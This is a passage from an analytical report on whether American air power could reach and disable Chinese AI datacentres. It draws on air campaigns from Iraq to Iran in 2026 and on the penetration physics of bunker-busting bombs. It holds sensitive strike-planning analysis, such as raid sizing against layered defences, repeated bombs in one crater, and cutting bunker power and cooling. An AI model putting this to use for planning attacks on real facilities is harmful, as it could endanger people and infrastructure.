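| 100 km | 700 km | 7 minutes | 1 minute |
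| 1,000 km | 1,600 km | 71 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 2,000 km | 2,600 km | 141 minutes | 20 minutes |

A missile that spends more than an hour over land gives the defender time to launch fighters and alert batteries along the route, but only if the defender keeps tracking the missile. Distance also limits which weapons the attacker can use. The American Tomahawk cruise missile has a published range of about 1,600 km, so from that launch point it could just reach the second site, with no range left for detours around batteries. To hit the third site, the attacker would have to bring the ship or submarine much closer or use aircraft to carry missiles inland.

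Strike aircraft rely on tankers, the large, slow planes that refuel others in flight. By the Department of War's figures, a J-16 with the long-range PL-17 missile can threaten tankers up to 1,400 km from its base, of which about 1,000 km is the fighter's combat radius. If American tankers stayed beyond that distance from fighter bases on the coast, strike aircraft would have to fly 2,400 km from their last refuelling to reach a site 1,000 km inland, and then fly back, which is far beyond a fighter's usual radius. The 1,400 km is a maximum, because the J-16 would have to find the tanker and get past its escorts. Long-range bombers depend less on tankers close to China, but they would still spend hours over or near defended territory.

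China could also attack the aircraft before they took off. Air University's *The Emergence of an Air and Space Superpower* points out that American bases on Okinawa, more than 600 km from the Chinese coast, are within reach of newer Chinese missiles. The Department of War thinks Chinese strikes would probably be effective out to 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles (about 2,800 to 3,700 km). A base farther away is safer, but every flight from it needs more fuel.

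### What is not publicly known

There is no public figure for how often an HQ-9 would destroy a modern American cruise missile, or for how far away a Chinese radar could track a stealth bomber well enough to guide an interceptor. A radar described as "anti-stealth" may be able to detect such an aircraft only some of the time. Outsiders also do not know how many interceptors China stores for each launcher, how quickly its crews reload, or whether any AI datacentre already has point defences.

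It is also uncertain how well China's crews are trained. China's armed forces have not fought in decades, and never with their present equipment and organisation. The Department of War blames corruption for faults such as malfunctioning missile silo lids, but reports no similar fault in air defence missiles. Foreign buyers have used some Chinese equipment in combat, but the performance of their crews and networks may be a poor guide to that of China's own.

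How much these gaps matter depends on the size of the raid. In the toy defence, raising the kill rate from 50 to 90 per cent cuts the survivors of a 30-weapon raid from five to about 0.1, so a small strike that would probably have succeeded would almost certainly fail. For a raid of 100, the same change only cuts survivors from 70 to 46. Keeping the kill rate at the original 70 per cent but letting each layer engage 40 weapons would cut them from 58 to 16. A planner preparing a large raid would therefore gain more from an accurate count of China's ready interceptors and working radars than from knowing exactly how often each interceptor hits.

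## How have air defences fared against real air campaigns?

No one has attacked China's air defences, so nobody can say how well they would work in a war. The best available evidence comes from air campaigns against other countries. Since 1991 the United States and its allies have fought past the defences of Iraq, Serbia, Syria and Iran. In June 2025 Israel did much the same to Iran, with American help only late in the campaign.

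None of these attackers needed to destroy every battery. The US Air Force defines air superiority as enough control of the air to operate at a given time and place "without prohibitive interference" (Roza 2026, *What the Iran war is teaching the US about air superiority*). By that definition, an attacker can have air superiority while the defender is still shooting and occasionally bringing down an aircraft.

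### Iraq and Serbia

Iraq's air defences looked formidable in January 1991. The Pentagon's official report on the war, quoted by the air power history website From Balloons to Drones, described the network around Baghdad as denser than those around most Eastern European cities during the Cold War. A French-built command system called KARI linked radars, fighters, and Soviet and European missiles. It had spare communication links and hardened command posts, according to Air Power Australia, an independent analysis site. But From Balloons to Drones' *Looking Back at Iraqi Air Defences during Operation DESERT STORM* notes that KARI ran through one national centre in Baghdad and a handful of regional ones, and that about 8,000 anti-aircraft guns reportedly operated outside it.

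The American-led coalition attacked the centres first. On the opening night helicopters destroyed two early-warning radars near the border, while stealthy F-117s and Tomahawk cruise missiles hit command posts. Decoy drones then flew towards Baghdad. When Iraqi crews switched on their radars to track them, aircraft following behind fired anti-radar missiles. The coalition used about 2,000 such missiles in six weeks of war, and claimed full control of the air after ten days.

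The coalition lost 38 aircraft in combat. Two-thirds of the US Air Force planes that Iraq shot down were flying below 12,000 feet (about 3,700 metres), according to figures from Congress's audit office that Roza cites. At that height they were within reach of guns and small heat-seeking missiles, which give no radar warning. Breaking the air defence network had done little to reduce either threat. Baghdad also stayed dangerous for longer than the rest of the country. On the third day, more than 70 F-16 fighters raided the city in daylight, and missiles shot down two of them. Commanders afterwards left the city centre mainly to F-117s and Tomahawks, so the coalition could still hit targets there, but only with a small part of its force.

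Serbia had fewer and older weapons than Iraq, and its crews used them more carefully. NATO bombed the country for 78 days in 1999 to force its troops out of Kosovo. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Balkan Air War* describes how Serbian crews, having studied Iraq's defeat, turned their radars on only long enough to fire a quick volley. Many of the launchers were small and mobile, and NATO had great trouble finding them.

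NATO's effort to suppress Serbia's air defences was out of proportion to their size. Serbia had an estimated 41 fire-control radars for its two main types of missile. NATO fired 743 anti-radar missiles, about 18 per radar, but could confirm only about three kills among some 25 mobile SA-6 batteries. According to Air Force Materiel Command, the Serbs launched as many missiles on the last day of the war as on the first.

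Yugoslav air defences hit very few NATO aircraft in 1999. NATO pilots saw nearly 700 missile launches, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Echoes From Allied Force*. *Operation Allied Force*, a study published by Air University, counts 38,004 NATO flights and two aircraft lost. That is roughly one aircraft lost for every 350 launches. Missile crews switched off their radars so soon that they could seldom guide a missile to a hit, and NATO made the task harder by keeping most of its aircraft above 15,000 feet.

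Serbia could not hide its bridges, refineries and power stations, and NATO kept hitting them throughout the war. The campaign still took far longer than its planners had expected. RAND's *Operation Allied Force*, a summary of the American research organisation's study of the war, calls it a suboptimal use of air power, despite the outcome. Some of the damage was also short-lived. In early May NATO dropped canisters of conductive fibre that short-circuited the grid and blacked out most of Serbia, but engineers restored most of the power within about a day. NATO had to attack the grid again, and later switched to explosives.

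Serbia's tactics protected its air-defence batteries but not the sites they were supposed to defend. A crew defending a datacentre would face the same choice. Keeping its radar off during a raid would probably save the crew but lose the datacentre. China's early-warning aircraft and linked radars give it more ways to avoid this choice than Serbia had.

### A single raid on Syria

The United States, Britain and France did not try to break Syria's defences in April 2018. They fired 105 missiles at three sites that they linked to chemical weapons, and stopped. Shaikh (2018), in *US, UK, France Launch Joint Missile Strike on Syria*, reports that the strike took nearly a week to plan and two minutes to carry out. He also lists the missiles by target:

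| Site | Missiles fired at it |
|---|---|
| Barzah research centre, Damascus | 76 |
| Him Shinshar storage facility | About 22 |
| Him Shinshar bunker | 7 |

The Pentagon said that every target was hit and every missile got through. According to RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, Lieutenant General Kenneth McKenzie told reporters that Syria had fired 40 interceptors, most of them after the last missile had landed. Russia said that Syrian crews shot down 71 of 103 missiles, including all those aimed at four air bases, but Washington said it had not attacked any air bases. DFRLab's *#SyriaStrikes* (2018), an open-source investigation, matched the satellite images in the American briefing to the three places the Pentagon had named.

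The images show that the strike succeeded, but they cannot prove that Syria failed to intercept any missiles. According to The Daily Beast, the strike destroyed three buildings at the Damascus site, which works out at about 25 missiles per building. The two types used there, the Tomahawk and the JASSM, both carry warheads of around 450 kg. The buildings would very likely have collapsed even if Syria had intercepted half the missiles. The planners presumably sent so many because they expected to lose some.

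Russia had much better S-300 and S-400 batteries in Syria, but McKenzie said none of them reacted. The raid therefore shows that a large salvo can overwhelm ageing Soviet equipment without a suppression campaign first. It provides no evidence about the S-400, which China also operates.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Iran lost several S-300 batteries to Israeli strikes in 2024, according to Israeli and American accounts. When Israel attacked again on 13 June 2025, its agents used drones they had smuggled into the country to hit air defences near Tehran while aircraft struck from outside. Three days later Israel claimed control of the air over the capital. It admitted losing drones but no crewed aircraft. Iran claimed to have shot down F-35s but offered no convincing evidence. Its defences were weakened enough that American bombers could fly in near the end of the twelve-day war and bomb the buried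 enrichment plant at Fordow.

The defences that the United States and Israel faced on 28 February 2026 were therefore only what remained of Iran's system. Even so, The Cipher Brief's *Iran Exposed a New Reality for U.S. Air Power*, an opinion article, says that they needed a massive effort to win air superiority, which took less than 100 hours. They first used cyberattacks and jamming to blind and deceive Iranian sensors. Stealth aircraft and stand-off missiles then destroyed radars and batteries, which let heavy bombers fly in with guided bombs.

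Accounts differ on how much of Iran's air defence system American forces destroyed. According to the Department of War's *Epic Fury Quelled for Now, Objectives Accomplished, U.S. Forces Remain Ready* (2026), General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that American forces had struck more than 1,500 air defence targets in 38 days and destroyed about 80 per cent of Iran's air defence systems. The same source quotes the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, as saying "we own their skies". Defense One (2026) reports that officials and analysts thought Hegseth might be overstating the success. *Iran's indigenous air defense systems rapidly replaced during war* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV, reports an Iranian claim that crews repaired or replaced damaged systems in the shortest possible time.

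The choice of weapons is better evidence of the state of the air defences than either government's statements. American forces opened the war with Tomahawks and JASSMs, stand-off missiles that cost about $3.5 million each. Cancian and Park's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* found that by the second week American forces were mostly dropping short-range guided bombs, which cost less than $100,000 each and have to be released within about 25 km of the target. Commanders would not have sent aircraft that close, hundreds of times a day, if they had expected many long-range batteries to be working.

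Yet Iran shot down an F-15E fighter on 3 April, the 35th day of the war. The National's *How Iran could have shot down US aircraft* (2026) offers an explanation from Nic Jenzen-Jones, an arms specialist. Weeks of bombing had badly degraded the big fixed sites, but Iran also had missiles that one person can carry or that fit on a civilian truck, and had spread them across the country for crews to use independently. These missiles have a short range and may get no help from the air-defence network, but they are very hard to find.

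The Americans lost more aircraft in the rescue than in the shootdown. Iranian fire hit an A-10 attack aircraft, which later crashed, and the Americans deliberately destroyed two special-operations transports. A rescue helicopter was damaged. *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) lists these aircraft, along with four light helicopters that American forces destroyed during rescue operations. An air force that lost a crew 1,000 km inside China would face a much harder rescue, or would have to forgo one.

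The same list, updated on 5 October, contains 81 American aircraft lost or damaged since February. More than half are MQ-9 Reapers, slow propeller-driven drones used for surveillance and attack, and at least 45 of these were lost. Iran shot down one F-15E, while friendly fire over Kuwait destroyed three. Press TV's *Iran Air Defense says 370 enemy aircraft struck in US-Israeli war* (2026) gives a far higher total. Iran's count includes Israeli aircraft and perhaps small drones, but the gap is still too large to take the Iranian figure at face value. Iran still had some air defences in mid-September, when American officials said it had recently brought down at least two more drones.

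The loss of so many Reapers suggests that slow drones would be a poor way to watch a defended datacentre for signs of repair after an attack.

| Campaign | State of the defence | Effort against it | Time to gain control of the air | Crewed aircraft lost in combat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Dense, with a central command network | About 2,000 anti-radar missiles | 10 days | 38 |
| Serbia, 1999 | Older, mobile, mostly silent | 743 anti-radar missiles | Never complete in 78 days | 2 |
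| Syria, 2018 | Old Soviet systems; Russian batteries held their fire | No separate campaign; 105 missiles at the targets | Not attempted | 0 |
| Iran, June 2025 | Damaged in 2024 | No full public count | 3 days, by Israel's account | 0, by Israel's account |
| Iran, 2026 | Badly damaged in 2025 | More than 1,500 air defence targets | About 4 days | 2 planes and 1 helicopter to enemy fire |

In all five campaigns, the attackers hit their highest-priority fixed targets, though their losses and the time they needed varied. Serbia's case suggests that a defender's tactics can matter as much as the quality of its missiles.

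### How much the defenders stopped

Iran's retaliation provides the largest public record of missile and drone attacks on modern, mostly American-made defences. The attacker was much weaker this time and could not suppress the defences from the air.

The UAE published the most detailed running totals. The first row comes from *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026), the second from a Reuters factbox (Mills, 2026), and the third from The National (2026), an Emirati newspaper.

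| UAE total up to | Ballistic missiles detected | Landed in the UAE | Drones detected | Drones not intercepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | 137 | 0 | 209 | 14 (7%) |
| Early March | 186 | 1 | 812 | 57 (7%) |
| 7 March | 205 | 2 | 1,184 | 74 (6%) |

If these claims are right, the UAE let through only about one drone in 16, but 74 still came down in about a week. Amazon says two struck its datacentres there. An attacker with plenty of cheap weapons can tolerate a very high interception rate.

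The UAE's totals cover eight days, or about 150 drones a day, and do not show how many arrived together. So although the percentages hardly changed as the totals grew, they do not prove that the country's defences resisted saturation. A country could stop 94 per cent of 1,184 drones over eight days and do much worse against 300 in an hour.

Neighbouring states reported widely varying results. In Mills's factbox, Qatar claimed to have shot down 98 of 101 ballistic missiles but only 24 of 39 drones, while Kuwait claimed all 178 missiles and all 384 drones. Bahrain announced how many it had destroyed but not how many were fired, so its interception rate can't be calculated. Cancian and Park caution that the United States had not independently verified the Gulf figures, and think they probably include weapons that American forces shot down. Arab News' *GCC received 83% of Iran’s missiles and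 drones* counts 4,391 missiles and drones launched at the six Gulf states and 930 at Israel. It calls the region's defences "an impenetrable shield", which is hard to reconcile with the damage on the ground.

The clearest tally for Israel comes from the June 2025 war. The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, counted 574 medium-range ballistic missiles fired at Israel and roughly 57 hits on populated areas, or about one in ten (JINSA 2025). This is not quite the same as leakage, because Israel tries not to use interceptors on missiles heading for empty ground, and the count excludes hits on military bases away from towns. For the 2026 war, JINSA's *Experts Warn of Growing Stockpile Vulnerability Among U.S. Allies* puts the share of Iranian missiles and drones intercepted across the region at more than 90 per cent.

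A defence can also intercept a high percentage of incoming weapons while running out of interceptors. JINSA cites estimates that Bahrain may have used up to 87 per cent of its Patriot interceptors, and the UAE and Kuwait about 75 per cent. By then Iran had switched from large barrages to small, frequent attacks, which kept crews on alert and firing. It also attacked the sensors that detect incoming weapons. The Jerusalem Post (2026) judges that these attacks showed that sensors were the most vulnerable part of the Gulf's layered defences, in countries that get only three to ten minutes' warning of an attack.

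A datacentre's defenders could also run short of interceptors if the attacker came back every few days, though China would have an advantage over Bahrain because it makes its own.

Russia is in some ways the most relevant defender, since it is even larger than China and has one of the world's biggest forces of surface-to-air missiles. Its record is also the hardest to assess, because its defence ministry announces how many Ukrainian drones its crews have shot down but seldom says how many were launched. On 11 March 2025 it claimed to have shot down 337 in one night, yet drones reached the Moscow region and killed at least three people. Ukraine's claims of damage are equally hard to check.

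What Ukraine hit is easier to establish than how much Russia stopped. Reuters calculated in August 2025 that recent drone attacks had shut down at least 17 per cent of Russia's oil refining capacity. In September the governor of Bashkortostan, a region more than 1,000 km from Ukraine, confirmed two attacks on the same petrochemical plant within a week. Ukraine managed this without winning control of the air over Russia. Its long-range drones are slow and mostly carry small warheads, and they got through because Russia has far too many refineries, depots and factories to protect each one properly. (The drones that Ukraine launched from lorries inside Russia that June avoided most of the defences altogether.)

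Russia's experience applies only partly to the defence of a few datacentres. Russia had to spread its short-range batteries over hundreds of possible targets. If China had five AI campuses to protect, it could put a dense ring of batteries around each, and small drones that succeeded against a thinly defended refinery might then achieve very little. If its AI effort depended on dozens of campuses, or on the ordinary power stations that supply them, China would be closer to Russia's position.

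### What carries over to China

In past air campaigns, attackers willing to accept the losses have usually been able to reach fixed targets, even when many of the defender's batteries survived. This gives some support to the view that a strike on China could get through, but most of the conditions that kept losses acceptable in those campaigns would be missing.

The most obvious difference between these countries and China is size. Iran has about a sixth of China's area, and the Yugoslavia of 1999, which was mostly Serbia, had about a hundredth. NATO aircraft could reach any part of Serbia from bases in Italy, and the 1991 coalition attacked Iraq from Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the sea. An American force could not surround China in this way, and its routes to inland targets would be much longer.

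The defenders' industries were also weaker than China's. Iraq and Serbia were both under arms embargoes and could not replace a modern radar. Iran made many of its own weapons, and its missile force has partly recovered despite the bombing. Hegseth said in April that Iran's stockpiles were "depleted and decimated". In November, *Iran races to rebuild missile arsenal* (Vilches Arguello, 2026) reported an Israeli assessment that Iran still had more than 1,700 ballistic missiles able to reach Israel, compared with about 2,500 before the war. Caine said the United States and Israel had bombed 90 per cent of Iran's weapons factories. China's industry is many times larger, and an attacker could not hope to do the same there.

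A defender can also attack the bases the aircraft fly from. Iraq let the coalition assemble its forces in Saudi Arabia for more than five months and hardly attacked the airfields there. Serbia did not attack NATO's bases in Italy. Iran did hit back. *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* (Scanlon, 2026) describes strikes on radars, satellite communications and aircraft at American bases in five countries.

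These attacks damaged more crewed American aircraft than Iran's air defences did. The Congressional Research Service counted 15 damaged in Iranian strikes on bases in Saudi Arabia and Jordan, including five tankers and an early-warning aircraft. Most of the fighters had only light damage and soon flew again. But a long flight into China would depend most on tankers and early-warning aircraft, and the United States has few early-warning aircraft to spare. China has more missiles than Iran, and the Pentagon expects them to be effective at much greater distances. A suppression campaign lasting four days, let alone ten, would give China time to use its missiles.

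The record also needs careful reading because governments choose their wars. The United States fought Iraq, Serbia, Syria and Iran partly because it expected to win in the air with tolerable losses. In December 1972 it sent B-52 bombers over North Vietnam, whose air defences it had not broken, and lost 15 of them in about 730 flights over 11 days. That loss rate, about 2 per cent per flight, was many times higher than in any recent campaign, though the bombers still hit railway yards and power plants around Hanoi. At that rate, a force would lose about a third of its bombers if each were sent on 20 flights. The United States could perhaps accept such losses once, but not as a way of keeping a datacentre shut for a year.

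An attacker could try to avoid a long campaign by copying the Syrian raid and firing one large salvo at the datacentre alone, without trying to take down the national air-defence network. The result would then depend almost entirely on the share of missiles that got through, which nobody knows. If the attacker fired 76 missiles at a site and the defence stopped none, as the Pentagon said happened at Damascus, all would arrive. If the defence stopped the same share of them as the UAE claimed to have stopped of Iran's drones, about five would arrive.

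## Can conventional bombs reach a hardened bunker?

In the Syrian raid, 76 missiles flattened three ordinary buildings. The same salvo would do very little damage to a datacentre under 80 metres of rock, even if every missile arrived. An attacker would need weapons that penetrate deep into the ground before exploding, or a way to cut the datacentre off from the outside, to stop it from operating.

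### Degrees of protection

The cheapest protection is a bank of earth or a concrete wall around a building. It stops fragments and weakens the blast of a near miss, but it does not stop a drone that dives onto the roof. A thick roof of reinforced concrete can stop a small warhead like those that hit AWS's buildings. It is much less effective against a penetrating bomb, which is heavy and has a thick steel case that lets it bury itself before exploding.

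For better protection, engineers dig a pit, build a concrete box in it and cover the box with earth. They may add a slab of very hard material near the surface to break up a bomb or set it off early. Iran built its main uranium enrichment halls, at Natanz, roughly this way.

A tunnel under a mountain is even stronger, because the rock overhead can be many times thicker than any roof a builder could pour. Iran put its second enrichment plant, Fordow, under a reported 80 to 90 metres of mountain. *Many Deaths Still Expected With Earth-Penetrating Nuclear Weapons* (2005), a news release about an American study, gives 250 metres as the typical depth of underground facilities, so Fordow is not especially deep.

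### How deep a bomb can go

That study, the US National Research Council's *Effects of Nuclear Earth-Penetrator and Other Weapons* (2005), is still a good public guide to the physics. It deals mainly with nuclear weapons, but conventional bombs penetrate the ground in the same way. It draws on a programme of more than 3,000 American penetration tests.

A bomb goes deeper if it is heavy for its width. In the equation the study uses, doubling the bomb's weight per square metre of cross-section adds about 60 per cent to the depth. Doubling its speed slightly more than doubles the depth, and a sharper nose helps a little. The material the bomb hits makes the biggest difference. The table shows the study's estimates for a slim 2,700 kg bomb that hits the ground at 500 metres a second, about as fast as a bomb can fall from a high-flying aircraft.

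| Material | Estimated depth |
|---|---|
| Silty clay | 79 m |
| Low-strength rock | 12.8 m |
| Medium-strength rock | 7.5 m |

Real rock has layers and cracks, so these figures are approximate. Some test penetrators have gone 50 per cent deeper than predicted.

A rocket could make a bomb strike faster, but the bomb also has to survive the deceleration. A bomb that strikes at 500 metres a second and stops within 7.5 metres decelerates at an average of 1,700 times the acceleration of gravity (1,700 g), peaking about 50% higher. If it strikes too fast, the case breaks or the parts inside fail. The study gives the example of a nuclear penetrator that could withstand 10,000 g. It could strike low-strength rock at up to 1,200 metres a second and reach a depth of 11.1 metres, but in medium-strength rock it was limited to 700 metres a second and 3.7 metres. Sloping layers can also push a bomb sideways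 and bend it. A thicker case helps, but leaves less room for explosive.

The depth at which a bomb explodes matters because an explosion at the surface puts little of its energy into the rock. Most of the energy goes into the air and into throwing out debris. The same explosive sends a much stronger shock into the ground when it is surrounded by rock. The National Research Council found that a nuclear weapon gets most of this benefit from a depth of only three metres, but a nuclear weapon releases far more energy than a conventional bomb, which carries a few tonnes of explosive at most. The shock also weakens quickly as it spreads. By the usual scaling rule, producing the same shock at twice the distance takes eight times as much explosive. A bomb that stops ten metres down would still have 70 metres of rock between it and a hall 80 metres deep.

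The committee concluded that conventional penetrating weapons could not reach many of the most important buried targets, but it was writing before the United States had its largest such weapon.

### The GBU-57

After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American evaluators found that their existing bombs could not reliably destroy deep bunkers, according to *GBU-57 MOP*, an entry in an online weapons reference. In response, the United States developed the GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator, which weighs 30,000 pounds (13,600 kg) and carries about 2.4 tonnes of explosive. Flight tests began in 2008, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator (MOP)*. TWZ's *Massive Ordnance Penetrator Bunker Buster Grows More Potent* reports that only the B-2 stealth bomber, which carries two, is certified to use it in combat.

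The GBU-57 is usually said to penetrate 200 feet (61 metres), but sources disagree about which material that figure applies to. Scientific American traces one version of the claim to a 2012 Congressional Research Service briefing, which reported 200 feet of concrete or bedrock with a strength of 5,000 pounds per square inch (34 megapascals), similar to a bridge deck. Schiff, in *Nuclear Bunker Busters*, cites another published figure of only 18 metres for concrete of the same strength. He calculates that the 61 metres must refer to soil, and that the bomb would go less than 20 metres into most rock.

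Schiff's calculation is one blogger's work, but the National Research Council's figures support it. The GBU-57 is five times as heavy as the bomb in the table and more than twice as wide, so its weight per square metre of cross-section is only slightly higher, at about 27,000 kg compared with 25,000. At the same speed, it would penetrate about 8 metres of medium-strength rock, 13 metres of low-strength rock or more than 80 metres of clay, according to the council's equation. The extra size mainly allows it to carry more explosive. The true figures are secret, and the official claim may rest on tests that outsiders have not seen, but no public evidence shows that one GBU-57 can get through 60 metres of hard rock.

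The size of the stock is also secret. According to the weapons reference, Boeing built 20, which may cover only the early orders. If 20 were the full total, the June 2025 strike would have used 70 per cent of the bombs. The Pentagon has since been buying replacements, and the Air Force is developing a successor, the GBU-76/B Next Generation Penetrator. Trevithick (2026), in *Trump’s Threat To Strike Iran’s Pickaxe Mountain Bunker’s “Front Door”*, does not expect it to enter service for some time.

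### The strike on Fordow and Natanz

The United States first used the GBU-57 in combat on 22 June 2025, Iranian time, near the end of Israel's twelve-day war with Iran. Seven B-2s flew a 37-hour round trip from Missouri. Six attacked Fordow with 12 bombs, and one attacked Natanz with two. The 14 bombs held roughly 34 tonnes (75,000 pounds) of explosive. *How the US bombarded Iranian nuclear sites while avoiding detection*, an Associated Press report (Amiri and Kinnard, 2025), gives a total of 420,000 pounds of explosives, which is the weight of the whole bombs, including their steel.

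About 125 aircraft took part in the US strike on Iran. They included tankers, F-22 and F-35 fighters, and decoy bombers that flew west while the strike force flew east, according to UA.News' *B-2 pilots describe 37-hour US strike mission against Iran*. A submarine fired Tomahawk cruise missiles at a third nuclear site, Isfahan.

Israel had spent more than a week destroying Iranian air defences. *B-2 pilots reveal how Israeli strikes cleared path for US attack* (Weiss, 2026) quotes the pilot who led the mission as saying that this "made it a lot safer for us". Iran never fired at the B-2s. The bombers had to fly close to the target because no missile can carry a bomb this heavy. To use the same weapon against an inland bunker in China, they would have to fly deep into air defences that nobody had yet weakened.

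At Fordow, American bombers aimed six bombs at each of two existing ventilation shafts that led down towards the enrichment hall. Iran had covered the shafts with concrete shortly before the attack, so planners had the first aircraft break the covers. According to General Caine, the later bombs flew down the open shafts at more than 1,000 feet (300 metres) a second and exploded inside the facility (Lerner, 2026, *Why Last Year's Bunker-Buster Success May Not Be Repeated At Pickaxe*).

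*New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, describes the method slightly differently. It attributes six craters to "double tapping", in which the second bomb falls into the hole left by the first and so explodes deeper. Either way, the bombs did not have to dig through 80 metres of solid rock. An attacker without a shaft to aim at would need roughly seven to ten bombs in the same hole to reach that depth, at 8 to 13 metres a bomb. Rubble falling back would raise the number, though rock broken by each explosion might lower it. Every bomb would also have to land within a few metres of the last, and jamming of satellite navigation would make that harder.

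The raid also depended on unusually good intelligence. American planners had watched Fordow since 2009, and CSIS thinks they may have had drawings of it. A planner might have only two or three years to study a new AI bunker.

### What the bombs did

President Trump said within hours that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment sites. CNN then reported an early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, that the core of the programme had survived and that the delay might be only months. Israel's atomic energy commission called the Fordow site "inoperable". Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), believed that the centrifuges there, which enrich uranium, were no longer working. Michigan Public's *Obliterated?* (2025) also quotes David Albright, a former weapons inspector, who expected serious damage but said it might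 be hard to know "unless someone goes in".

Later assessments tend to describe the damage to Iran's nuclear sites as severe. Albright's Institute for Science and International Security called it extensive and in many cases catastrophic in its *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*. In another report, quoted by Israel National News, the institute said that Iran no longer had an identifiable route to weapon-grade uranium through its centrifuge plants, but cautioned that it had no data on whether any centrifuges had survived. CSIS's *Damage to Iran’s Nuclear Program* found that some infrastructure remained intact.

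These judgements are partly about different things. "Inoperable" and "not eliminated" may both be right, because Fordow could be out of action while Iran kept uranium and spare centrifuges elsewhere. But 17 months after the strike, there was still no detailed public account of the inside of Fordow.

### A site that may be too deep

The war of 2026 added little to the evidence about penetrating bombs. American and Israeli forces concentrated on sites linked to building a weapon and did little new damage to the enrichment plants they had already hit, according to satellite analysis reported by The Jerusalem Post. They also did not strike Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex two kilometres from Natanz that experts told The Irish Times may be too deep for the GBU-57 (*Suspected Iranian nuclear site may be beyond Trump’s reach*, 2026).

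Estimates of the thickness of rock above the tunnels range from 80 to 145 metres. CSIS warns that some of these estimates rely on the spoil heaps outside, which show how much rock Iran has removed but not where the tunnels run. The mountain is granite, which is usually strong. Nobody outside Iran knows whether the site has straight ventilation shafts like Fordow's. Lerner points out that engineers can use angled or bent passages instead.

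The fact that Pickaxe Mountain has not been attacked does not prove that it is invulnerable. Albright said he had been told that the attackers spared it because it held nothing valuable enough to strike. By July 2026, Israeli intelligence claimed that Iran had moved centrifuges there, and Trump was promising to hit it. CSIS could not confirm the claim, and its images suggested that the site was not yet ready for enrichment. In late November, Trump was still saying that the United States would "absolutely hit" the site if strikes resumed (Rai, 2026, *US could hit Iran's Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site if strikes resume*).

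The Pentagon's preparations suggest that it has doubts about the GBU-57. Four days before the war began in February, it signed a $1.2 million emergency contract to repair an underground test site in New Mexico. CNN's sources, cited in Ynet's *Iran accelerates construction at deeply buried nuclear site* (2026), linked the repairs to the need for a way to attack Iran's deepest facilities. Al-Monitor's *Iran’s Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump’s military options* (2026) reports that a Pentagon agency has hurried to test munitions that may penetrate deeper.

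| Site | Protection | American attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz | Halls under concrete and earth | 2 GBU-57s | Severe damage |
| Fordow | 80–90 m of mountain, with two known shafts | 12 GBU-57s | Probably out of action; condition inside unclear |
| Isfahan tunnels | Deep tunnels | Tomahawks at the entrances | Entrances blocked; uranium probably still inside |
| Pickaxe Mountain | Perhaps 80–145 m of granite | None by late November 2026 | Construction continued |

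### Closing a bunker instead of destroying it

At Isfahan, the United States fired cruise missiles at the tunnel entrances, which are near the surface and easy to find, rather than trying to reach the tunnels from above. Israel did something similar at Fordow, where it bombed the access routes the day after the American raid. CSIS thinks the Pentagon might prefer this approach at Pickaxe Mountain too. Attacking the entrances requires no B-2s or scarce bombs, and a state that could not break a bunker could still do it.

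The weakness of attacking a bunker's entrances is that the owner can dig back in. A missile brings down rock near the mouth of a tunnel, but the chamber further in may be untouched. Crews can clear the rubble and prop up the roof, or cut a new tunnel around the blockage. Iran has filled in some of its own entrances, which keeps out commandos and adds protection against missiles, and it evidently expects to be able to dig them out again. It has also built U-shaped bends into the entrances at Pickaxe Mountain, so that a missile can't fly straight in and less of the blast travels down the tunnel.

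The attacker therefore has to keep watching and strike whenever excavators appear. Trevithick says the United States is doing this at Isfahan and could in theory continue indefinitely. This is feasible because Iran's air defences are too weak to keep American weapons away, but China's are much stronger.

Cutting off power and cooling is a better way to stop a bunker that has to keep running. Its power lines, transformers, cooling equipment and air intakes may be outside or close to the surface, where ordinary missiles can reach them. Israel's attack on the Natanz enrichment plant in Iran is a partial example. On 13 June 2025, Israel destroyed the plant's electrical supply before any bomb had reached the underground halls. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the agency's board three days later that the sudden loss of power might have damaged the centrifuges below. An owner can defend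 against this by keeping generators and fuel inside the bunker, though generators also need air and give off heat.

### Chips are not centrifuges

Nobody is known to have bombed a bunker full of AI chips, so the comparison with Fordow is mostly inferred from how the machines work. A chip has no moving parts, whereas a centrifuge is a thin tube that spins at tens of thousands of revolutions a minute, and a small disturbance can make it hit its casing. Grossi cited this extreme sensitivity to vibration when he predicted heavy damage at Fordow.

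| Danger | Centrifuges | AI chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock through the rock | Can wreck machines while they spin | Would probably break some connections, pipes and racks; many chips might survive | IAEA judgement for centrifuges; inference for chips |
| Sudden loss of power | May crash as they slow down | Stop at once and can usually restart | IAEA judgement for centrifuges; ordinary datacentre experience for chips |
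| Loss of cooling | Less urgent | Overheat and shut down within minutes | Inference for centrifuges; ordinary datacentre experience for chips |
| Dust and smoke | Can contaminate sealed equipment if it breaks open | Can clog fans and corrode or short-circuit boards; crews might clean some of them | Inference |
| Blocked entrances | Stop supplies and repairs | Work could continue while power, cooling and data links lasted | Inference |
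| Months without upkeep | Machines may deteriorate | Damp could corrode boards and spoil coolant | Trevithick makes the general point; inference for both machines |

If these inferences are right, a strike that shook a bunker without breaking into it would do less lasting harm to chips than to centrifuges. The owner could reduce the harm further by mounting the racks on springs, as the American military did with whole buildings inside its Cheyenne Mountain command centre. But a bomb that exploded inside the hall, as Caine said happened at Fordow, would probably ruin most of the equipment nearby through blast, fire and burst coolant pipes.

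Iran has to dig out the uranium at Isfahan before it can use it, but a datacentre with blocked entrances could still send out its results by cable. The blockage would keep out repair crews and new chips, but might not stop a training run already under way. Cutting the power or cooling would stop the run, but only until the owner restored the supply.

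## Could a datacentre that large be buried or hidden?

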